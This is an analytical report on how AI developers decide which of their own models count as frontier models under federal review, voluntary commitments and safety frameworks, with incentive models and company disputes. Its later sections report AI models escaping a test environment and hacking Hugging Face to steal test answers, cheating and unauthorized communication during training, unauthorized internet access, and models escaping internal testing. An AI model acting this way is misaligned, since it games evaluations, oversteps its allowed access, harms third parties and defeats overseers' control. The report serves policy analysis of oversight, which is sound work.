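### Silence when the list is secret

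Unraveling can't start unless someone can see which developers have designated their models. The agencies kept the framework secret, and in August the White House would not say when companies would begin using it, The Next Web reported. A hospital choosing between two models therefore can't tell whether only one of them went through the review.

A developer could announce that its model had been reviewed, but customers couldn't check what the reviewers found. The order also allows nondisclosure requirements when a company gives the government access to a covered model, and it doesn't say whether they would stop the company from advertising that it had done so. Such announcements therefore probably can't start an unraveling, in which customers' suspicion of unreviewed models pushes other developers to designate theirs.

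Officials are in a better position because they know who has approached them. They could treat a large developer's silence as a bad sign, particularly if it attended the August briefing and can't plausibly claim not to know the rules. They can conclude much less from the silence of the smaller and open-source companies that, according to Stan, the White House largely left out of the preview. Those companies are like the uninformed ones in Dye's argument. Unraveling might therefore happen only among a few large companies, with the government watching.

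Even then, officials would have to work out why a developer had not designated a model. In the five-model example, models differ in a single quality, and more of it is always better, but a covered frontier model is both more capable and more dangerous than others. A developer that doesn't designate its model might have a dangerous one, or a mediocre one that it would rather not have compared with the best.

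### What designation would tell a competitor

Publishing the list of covered models would make silence easier to interpret, but it would also let every developer see which competitors had built a powerful model. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyzes how this affects a laboratory's incentives.

In Ding's model, a laboratory has found a dangerous capability and can publish proof of it. Defenders use the warning to protect themselves. A rival uses it to guess whether the laboratory has pulled ahead, and may speed up its own research. A more advanced laboratory has more to lose from a rival speeding up, so it publishes less often. A program that depended on public warnings would therefore tend to miss the most advanced work, even if that work were no more dangerous than the rest.

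Suppose, for example, that 60% of laboratories with such a finding are advanced, and that a rival will speed up only if it thinks the laboratory behind the warning is at least 50% likely to be one of them. A warning is worth 70 to the laboratory that issues it, before subtracting the cost of preparing it, which ranges from 0 to 200, and any loss from a rival speeding up. That loss is 60 for an advanced laboratory and 20 for a less advanced one. According to Ding's formulas, 20% of the advanced laboratories and 30% of the others will issue a warning, and the rival will respond to a warning by speeding up half the time. If the rival always sped up, so few advanced laboratories would issue warnings that a warning would no longer give it enough reason to do so.

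If the government now pays laboratories for warnings, so that each is worth 105, the shares that issue one rise to 30% and 45%, but the rival speeds up after three warnings out of four. With or without the payments, half the warnings come from advanced laboratories. An official who looked only at the number and source of the warnings would think the payments had worked, and would not see that the race had become faster.

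Ding also finds that payments can remove a built-in safeguard. If a laboratory gains from a warning only because it makes a shared accident less likely, it will warn only when the warning does more good than the rival's acceleration does harm. A laboratory that is also paid may warn even when the acceleration does more harm. Raising b to bring in more models could therefore make an accident more likely, although in the earlier example it seemed only to add expense.

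The model is purely theoretical, and it leaves out the performance figures that companies often publish with their warnings. Competitors can learn about a company's progress directly from those figures. Ding notes that public records can't show whether any real warning changed a competitor's schedule.

With a confidential channel, some advanced laboratories use the private route instead of warning publicly, so the rival speeds up less often in response to public warnings. The federal review is also confidential, which benefits developers that come forward, but only the list of covered models needs to stay secret for them to benefit. The government could publish the criteria without revealing who was ahead. Fewer developers could then plead ignorance, and officials could draw firmer conclusions when a developer stayed silent.

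The coalition that called for the framework's publication in September wanted something close to this. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts of the framework, and they did not ask for a list of models.

### Reasons to seek the label

If b is larger than c, a developer gains from coming forward even if nobody would ever challenge it for staying out. Suppose a harmless model would cost only 10 to review. With b at 20, its developer would submit it even at p = 0, which is how over-designation begins. Under the federal order, officials can decide that such a model isn't covered, but they have to spend time examining it first. Under the September accord, the developer applies the label itself and doesn't need anyone's agreement.

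Official attention can help sell a product. Erlei and colleagues cite certification experiments in which buyers paid considerably more for quality that a credible third party had verified. The federal tests measure how good a model is at hacking, so the label would be evidence that a model is powerful, not that it is safe. Some customers might not notice the difference, and others might want a powerful model.

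Developers already accuse each other of advertising in this way. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it restricted access while defenders fixed them. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing", according to Ding. That was a competitor's opinion and is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, but a government label would make such advertising more convincing.

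Designation can also protect a company from blame. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of a voluntary program in the chemical industry, describes membership as a form of insurance. After an accident, a member can argue that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. An AI developer could say that the government had its model for 30 days and raised no objection. The argument might impress a jury even if the reviewers had tested only for hacking and the accident involved a biological weapon.

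Finally, a large developer may benefit from a review that its smaller competitors find hard to afford. A $60 million review would cost 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 30% for one with revenue of $200 million. If the largest developers submitted everything they built, customers might come to expect a review from everyone. The coalition warned in its letter that secrecy could have a similar result, because a framework that only the largest companies have seen could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench their models. It gave no example of a company using the program this way, and a developer would have to pay for many unnecessary reviews to establish such an expectation. Of the reasons for over-designation, this one seems the least likely to persuade a company by itself.

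### Who joined the chemical industry's program

The federal review is too new and too secret to provide good data on who joins. Researchers have studied older voluntary programs more closely. King and Lenox's study is among the most relevant because it compares members with companies that stayed out.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade group, started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The program had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. They also assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check it. When the program was studied, the association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board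 members described the approach as gentle, with no enforcement behind it.

King and Lenox used reports on toxic emissions that US law required factories to file. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and industry. To measure how well known a company was, they asked business students whether they recognized its name or brands.

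The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals. They also polluted more than others in the same line of business and tended to work in dirtier lines of business.

Membership didn't make companies improve faster. After 1989, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. In some analyses members improved more slowly than non-members, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the program did harm, but more confident that it hadn't helped members improve faster.

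The data have other weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than nonmembers, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. The program also covered things the emissions reports don't measure, such as preparing for emergencies. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the period, and the program may have contributed by directing public pressure at companies outside it.

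The inequality can explain both these results and the earlier example, where the risky model stayed out, although they seem to conflict. Responsible Care involved no inspection, so joining cost a dirty company little more than a clean one. But the dirty company got more from membership, because it was more likely to need the protection. If joining costs every company 30, and the protection is worth 10 to a clean company and 50 to a dirty one, only the dirty company joins, even at p = 0. A voluntary program without scrutiny therefore tends to attract companies that need protection, and adding scrutiny without a penalty for staying out drives them away.

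Developers of risky models have a reason to avoid the federal review if its tests are demanding and reviewers follow up on what they find. But if the review turns out to be a formality that a company can cite in court, those developers have the most reason to take part.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the nuclear industry set up to police itself. The scholar Joseph Rees had judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could turn to a federal regulator, and twice it gave the regulator its own assessments, one of which led to a shutdown. Power companies therefore faced a substantial p·s in the inequality. But the industry was also small, and regulation limited competition within it, so the institute's access to the regulator may not fully explain its success.

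By 2002 the industry was answering critics of Responsible Care by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later viewed the program more favorably. His account in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* cites a federal report that credits his research with Lenox for helping the program "achieve its promise". He found that effective programs put members under outside pressure, from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often had third parties check compliance. His praise doesn't contradict his earlier findings with Lenox, because the program had no outside checks when they studied it and had since moved toward them.

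### When it pays to let companies report themselves

Relying on companies to come forward can still improve enforcement. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to a standard economic model in which an authority catches only some of the people who cause harm. They found two advantages. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one.

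With the earlier figures, a company that hides a violation has a 20% chance of losing 400, for an expected loss of 80. If the authority offers a fixed penalty of slightly less than 80 to any company that reports itself, every violator does better by reporting. Breaking the rule still costs nearly 80, so the deterrent is almost as strong as before, and the authority has fewer cases to investigate.

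In a model review, c replaces the fixed penalty. After subtracting the benefit of 20, the safe developer loses 40 by coming forward and the risky one loses 160. Only the safe developer reports, because its loss is below 80 and the risky developer's is above it.

An authority that fines polluters can set the penalty for those who report themselves as low as it likes. An agency reviewing AI models has less control over the burden of designating a model, because much of that burden depends on the test results. The agency could promise never to delay a model by more than 30 days, but it would then have to allow the release of a dangerous model once the 30 days were up. Without that promise, it has to deter developers from leaving models out, either by finding more of the omitted models or by punishing omissions more severely.

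The savings Kaplow and Shavell describe therefore come only from companies that report. To keep p at 0.2, the agency still has to look for models that nobody has submitted, and companies have to believe it is looking.

Their approach also suits violations that the violator knows about. A factory owner who has dumped waste in a river knows there is something to report. A developer that was not at the August briefing may not know whether its model meets a classified threshold, and a heavier penalty won't help it find out. The penalty might instead lead cautious developers to submit every model they build.

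## What AI companies have done when they applied the label themselves

AI companies were deciding which of their own models counted as frontier models long before the federal review existed. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed voluntary commitments at the White House, which included testing new models for dangerous capabilities and publishing reports on them. In practice, each company decided which of its models the commitments covered.

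### Two scope clauses from 2023

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and three other models as examples of that frontier. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, signed in September. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, applies to models more powerful overall than the signing company's most advanced model.

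Suppose a company's best model scores 60 on a test of general ability that everyone accepts, and the best model anyone has released scores 90. The company now builds a model that scores 75. Under the July clause the new model is out of scope, because 75 is less than 90. Under the September clause it is in scope, because 75 is more than 60. Only the September clause would therefore require the company to publish a safety report.

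The clause probably changed because of who was signing. Adobe and IBM weren't competing to build the most powerful model in the world, so under the July clause they could have signed without ever releasing a model that the commitments covered. But the September clause is sometimes less strict. If a company keeps a model that scores 100 for internal use and releases one that scores 95, and no other model on the market scores as high, the July clause covers the release. The September clause doesn't, because the company has already produced something better.

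Neither clause explains how to measure overall power or who should measure it. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4 and nearly every later flagship is in scope. If it refers to the day a new model comes out, only a model more powerful than all earlier ones is in scope. The second reading seems more natural, and it lets a company release several strong models in a row and report on very few of them.

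*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 15 signatories and Apple, which joined in 2024, on 30 indicators taken from the commitments. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The paper used only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, so a company that did the work without disclosing it could also score low. It also found that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments. None of its indicators covers how a company decided which models were in scope, so a company could have scored well by reporting thoroughly on the models it chose to count.

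### Models that companies left out

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025 without a system card, the document in which it normally reports a model's safety tests. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and so would not get its own card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Researchers accused the company of lowering its transparency standards. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's fuller reason, which was partly that the model introduced no new kinds of input or output, such as images or sound, and no new ways of interacting with it.

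If the July 2023 clause is the standard, OpenAI was probably right. It described GPT-4.1 as better than some of its existing models on certain tests, which is a much weaker claim than being more powerful overall than the industry's best models. But the point about modalities was OpenAI's own criterion, not part of that clause. A model could become much better at hacking while still taking in and producing only text. The critics were judging the release by OpenAI's usual practice of publishing a card.

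Google gave a different kind of reason for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its name for a similar safety document. It opened the model to the public for free on March 25, 2025, and advertised it as its most capable yet and as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", as Fortune (2025) reported. In early April, the head of product for Gemini said the company considered this an "experimental" release, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI.

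Google later published a six-page model card and promised a longer technical report once the final version of the model was fully available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

The dispute continued in August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, replied in TIME that it was meeting those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

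Google's position was weaker than OpenAI's. Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as being at the industry frontier, so it could hardly argue that the model was too weak to count. Instead, it relied on the release being "experimental", although anyone could use the model and could misuse it just as they could a finished product. Google's reply about outside testers may well be accurate, but the lawmakers were complaining about what Google had published and when. As long as "experimental" was a reason to wait, Google could delay publication until it decided to drop the label.

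xAI made a similar argument despite having set a numerical threshold. In August 2025 the company published a safety framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for programming, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on findings from a watchdog group called the Midas Project. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on a computer than in one that only chats.

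xAI's next disputed score was 49%, for Grok 4.1 Thinking. That may mean xAI had trained the model to be more honest, or only that it had trained the model to do better on the test. In the earlier case nobody disagreed about the number. The company had added an exception for programming models when it needed one, at least on Gallagher's account.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

By then many companies had replaced the single label "frontier" with more specific ones. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds at which the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before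 OpenAI releases it, and a model at "Critical" needs them even during development. OpenAI wrote the definitions, and its leadership decides whether a model meets them.

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first OpenAI model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Chief executive Sam Altman described it as the first to hit High, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold and applied the label because it could not rule that out.

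The decision rested on three sets of tests:

- puzzles from professional hacking competitions
- real flaws in web applications, which the model had to find and exploit
- simulated networks, which it had to attack in several steps without help

OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High. Earlier models had failed at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, completing 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. But Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave it another set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none of them. Given the mixed evidence, OpenAI chose the stricter label.

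The Midas Project complained within days that OpenAI had failed to do what the label required. The group argued that a High rating in cybersecurity obliged OpenAI to guard against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). SB 53, which had taken effect in January, requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish, so violating one could now lead to a fine.

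OpenAI answered that those safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and explained its intended meaning in the system card released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release, and that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

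The system card contains considerable support for the critics' case on autonomy. In it, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. It also described the hacking results as suggesting "improved long-horizon autonomy" and reported that CAISI, which had early access, had seen the model keep making progress through tens of hours of analysis. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the kind of autonomy OpenAI had in mind, but it is hard to see how the company could have ruled it out.

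OpenAI applied the label when it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking ability, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy even though it had no reliable way to rule that out either. The readiness of its safeguards may explain the difference. OpenAI had spent months preparing safeguards against criminals who might use the model to hack. A finding of long-range autonomy would have required safeguards that it didn't have ready. Its monitoring of models inside the company reviewed their activity only afterwards, and OpenAI concedes in the card that this would not have been adequate protection against the internal risks.

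A more innocent explanation is that OpenAI had good hacking tests with agreed pass marks but nothing comparable for autonomy. Without a pass mark, a rule of assuming the worst might apply to every model the company makes. But that would be a reason to get a better test before release, and the lack of one isn't evidence that the model was safe.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

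### After the Hugging Face attack

The argument about autonomy resumed in July, when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI had rated Sol and the two cheaper GPT-5.6 models as High that same month in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). So when the company said in June that GPT-5.6 had not crossed the risk threshold, it presumably meant the Critical threshold.

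Several safety experts thought the attack showed that at least one of the models had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI's policy was to halt development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines* that OpenAI did not answer specific questions about whether the models were Critical. The company promised a technical report once it had finished reviewing the incident.

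Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, believed a plain reading of the policy pointed to Critical. He also saw how OpenAI might disagree, because the definition calls for new exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. The models had worked without human direction for days, so Johnston asked where the safeguards were now that autonomy was no longer in doubt. His question is fair for the July models, but their autonomy doesn't establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

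In September the Midas Project made a second complaint, about labels that OpenAI had not applied. In May OpenAI had published a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53. The framework says OpenAI is supposed to put each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 release or GPT-6 Astra, its newest model.

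OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework, which it had adopted voluntarily, the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document, which it had written for the law, explained how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI had labeled its models under the voluntary framework and left the labels under the newer document blank. OpenAI's defense is reasonable for cyberattacks, because it did publish a rating under a different name, but not for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't rate.

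The state eventually acted, though apparently not on either complaint. The attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued OpenAI on November 16. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies, but its caption cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53.

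OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Whether the company misread its own framework in February appears to remain unresolved, but a court could address the question indirectly if the state pursues the claim about internal policies.

### Labels that companies applied early

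OpenAI has also been willing to err in the other direction. In June 2025 it warned that its coming models might increase the risk of biological weapons. In July it gave a High rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks for users, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It then treated later models in the GPT-5 family as High in biology as well.

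OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. With scores rising that fast, a model could pass the High threshold before anyone had designed a test good enough to confirm it. In December, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. By July 2026, it was applying the High label even to Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

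A default like this makes it less likely that a dangerous model goes without the safeguards, but it also makes the label less informative. Someone who reads that Sol and Luna are both labeled High learns which category of precautions OpenAI has taken, but not whether Luna has capabilities anything like Sol's.

The High label also did fairly little harm to OpenAI's business. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use GPT-5.3-Codex from the start, while OpenAI held back the full access that would let other firms automate their use of the model at scale. OpenAI lost some early business as a result but still launched the model.

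The Critical label looked much more burdensome, since it was supposed to interrupt development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in its unreleased Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On September 3, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

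OpenAI promptly and publicly gave its most alarming label to its most important product, weeks after declining to say whether the Hugging Face models deserved it. This is the best evidence against a purely cynical view of self-designation. But OpenAI still launched the product broadly four weeks after labeling it. The company says it significantly strengthened its protections in between. If those protections are good enough, the policy worked as written, but OpenAI itself made that judgment.

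Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, which is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The same month METR, which had reviewed the company's August risk report, concluded that the report understated how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work. The November designation was early judged by what current models had demonstrably done, but it may look less early to someone who accepts METR's view of August. METR's criticism doesn't establish that Anthropic had passed the threshold by August, but it is a reason not to infer from one cautious announcement that the company's earlier assessments were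 also cautious. A company about to sell shares also has a legal interest in warning investors about anything that might matter, so it is easy to be cautious in a securities filing.

The label had also become less burdensome for Anthropic. In the original version of its policy, the company promised to pause development if a model crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. According to Gallagher, Anthropic dropped the core promise to pause in February 2026, nine months before it announced that it had met the research threshold.

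The incentive model predicts this sequence, since a company should be more willing to apply a label once the label has milder consequences. Anthropic's models also improved greatly during those nine months, so the company might have made the same announcement under the old policy. But if Karnofsky is right about the pressure, a threshold with drastic consequences can make a company's own measurements less trustworthy, even when everyone is trying to be honest.

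### Why the known cases are unusual

All of these cases involve four companies, and most involve OpenAI. That doesn't make OpenAI the worst offender, because critics need published documents to find contradictions, so a count of public disputes makes companies that disclose more look worse. OpenAI had the highest score in the study by Wang and colleagues, and the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's test results with the label because the company regularly publishes them. A smaller developer that publishes nothing can leave out a dangerous model without appearing in the record.

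The models are unusual too, because almost all were major releases by famous companies. The exception, the unreleased model in the July attack, became publicly known only because it had broken into another company. Nobody writes an article when a developer correctly decides that a minor model doesn't qualify. No one outside the companies knows how many decisions they made, so these cases can't provide even a rough rate of under-designation.

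Much of the criticism also comes from a few advocacy groups. The Midas Project made both complaints under SB 53 and supplied the findings behind Gallagher's article, and PauseAI published the British lawmakers' letter. These groups chose cases that supported their argument for stricter rules. This selection is less of a concern for GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI's own system card partly supports the complaint, than for xAI, where this report relies mainly on a critic's summary.

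However, even a few cases show that a company can release a model based on its own interpretation without an outsider overruling it first. This happened with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok Code Fast 1 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after the criticism began, so public pressure may have produced some documentation, but people were already using the model by then.

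OpenAI cautiously applied one label to a model and avoided another for the same model, so companies neither always minimize their labels nor always apply them cautiously when unsure. It is harder to tell whether cost was the reason, because the label OpenAI avoided was both the more expensive one and the one it had no good way to test. Separating the two explanations would require a list of every model a company had assessed, including those it never released, with the test scores and the label it chose. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership review those results before deciding, and outsiders see only what OpenAI publishes.

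## What exactly is designated: a model, a version, a product or a company

Even a complete list of the models a company had assessed would depend on what the company counted as a model. Executive Order 14409 doesn't define "model", and the Federal Register text doesn't specify when an updated model becomes a new one or whether the software around a model is part of it. The August framework may not help much either. One source told Axios that the framework's definition amounts to the government telling companies they know when they are making a new frontier model.

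A developer can control coverage even when the criterion is clear. Suppose a program covers any model that scores 70 or more on an official hacking test that everyone accepts. A developer sells a model that scores 60 by itself and 78 with the software tools that come with it. The model is covered if the program applies to products, but not if it applies to models alone. The developer can therefore determine coverage by choosing whether to submit the model with its tools, without disputing the threshold or the score.

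### Where one model ends and the next begins

A developer that keeps training a model after a review can defensibly call the result the same model, since nobody wants a 30-day review of every small fix. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) agree that requiring significant disclosures after every minor change to a model's weights would make little sense.

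Minor changes add up, though. Suppose the threshold for coverage is 70, and officials score a model at 60 and tell the developer that it isn't covered. The developer then releases four updates that score 63, 66, 69 and 72. If the rule requires a new test only when an update gains 5 points on the previous version, the model passes 70 without being retested. If the rule compares each update with the last version officials tested, they retest the model at 66 and again at 72, when it enters the program. The developer would need a way to measure its own progress between tests, which is difficult when the official benchmark is classified.

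A limit on additional training compute would be easier to check but less reliable. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that the later stages of training used only 10% to 20% of a model's training compute. Yet OpenAI's o1, which relied heavily on new methods in those stages, did much better than other frontier models at mathematics and programming.

A similar problem arises with a checkpoint, a copy of a model that its developer saves partway through training. A developer that shows officials an early checkpoint and learns that it isn't covered could reasonably say it has followed the procedure. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating and unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. A test early in that run could have missed much of the problem.

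Officials could settle the checkpoint case by tying their answer to one exact set of weights, identified by a digital fingerprint, and treating that answer as provisional until they had briefly tested the final version. The developer would still get an early warning. The officials' August request for models close to release is consistent with this approach, but it was only encouragement.

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Size is a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and programming a few months later, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the mini models crossed the usual compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The developer of a distilled model can still argue, perhaps correctly, that it is not state-of-the-art because it has its own weights, took little compute to train and is weaker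 than the original.

If a rule covered every descendant of a covered model, it would be hard to decide what counts as a descendant. Developers use models to produce training data for other models, and a covered model might help discover a design that its developer then uses for a dozen more. A rule that counted every such link would soon cover everything a large company built. It would be more practical to presume that a model distilled from a covered one is also covered until its developer shows, with test results, that it lacks the dangerous capability. Even that rule would be hard to apply to a competitor that distilled the model by buying access to it, since the competitor might not admit where its training data came from.

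A developer has an interest in calling an updated model the same as one officials have cleared, and in calling a distilled model different from one officials have labeled as covered. Each claim can be reasonable, but a program that lets the developer decide each time what counts as the same model will tend to miss both models.

A model with better software tools may be much more dangerous than the model alone, so the model may be the wrong thing to test. A developer that adds such tools to an ordinary model can say that the order covers models and that its model hasn't changed. If another company built the tools, that company can say that it never made a model. By these arguments, neither company has anything to designate. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are really less dangerous than one large model. According to OpenAI, agents in the Hugging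 Face attack that shared their discoveries became far more capable than any one of them would have been alone.

The simplest rule is to test a model with the best tools and the most computing time that its developer uses or sells. The developer can't anticipate everything customers will build, so officials would also need the right to retest the model when better tools appear.

Finally, a company can sell one model under two names. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the underlying model was the same. Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 lacked some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic used the same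 arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

A developer in this position could say that it has one model and needs one review. It could also say that it has two products, and that the public one doesn't qualify because the weaker model answers anyone who asks for help with an attack. The second argument holds only while the safeguards work, since a user who gets around them has something close to the restricted version. Anthropic had little use for this argument because it released Mythos 5 in collaboration with the government, but another developer might make it.

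Officials could avoid the dispute by testing the shared model without safeguards to decide whether it is covered, then testing each product's safeguards to decide who can have that product. The Commerce Department ended up with a similar arrangement in the summer, when it lifted its export controls on both models but only Mythos 5 remained restricted.

### Models that stay inside the company

Under the order, the government's 30 days with a model come before a planned release. If the developer doesn't plan to release the model, the 30 days never begin. The developer may still ask whether the model is covered, but it has little reason to without a launch to prepare for.

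In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. One of them, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A program that designated models only upon release would not have covered it.

In July, OpenAI called the model "pre-release", which suggested that a launch, and perhaps a review, would follow. In August it called the model "internal-only", which suggested neither. "Pre-release" may have loosely meant that the model wasn't on the market, and there is no sign that OpenAI chose either term to avoid a review. But under a release trigger, the government would see a model that was headed for release and not one kept internal, and that difference depends on plans that outsiders can't check and the company can change.

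Even for a model that its developer does release, a review just before launch comes late, because the developer may already have been running the model for months. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents gaining unauthorized internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant that access was, and the company did not connect its models with the Hugging Face attack until July 20. A rule that relies on the company to come forward therefore depends on the right people inside the company knowing what its models have done.

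The problem extends beyond OpenAI and American rules. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the attack probably falls outside the European AI Act's reporting rules. The act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and only providers of models already on the market must report serious incidents. Companies run their most demanding capability tests before release, so the exemption covers the stage when such an accident is most likely. Küsters notes that in aviation, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

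His reading may be too simple for this incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, took part by copying some private test data from Hugging Face. A regulator could argue that the reporting duty applied to Sol, though OpenAI could reply that it was running Sol in an internal test with weaker safeguards. The duty seems not to have covered the unreleased model, which did most of the damage.

Axios found that the federal framework includes no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release, and that existing state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face. Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from the two companies involved. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards should cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

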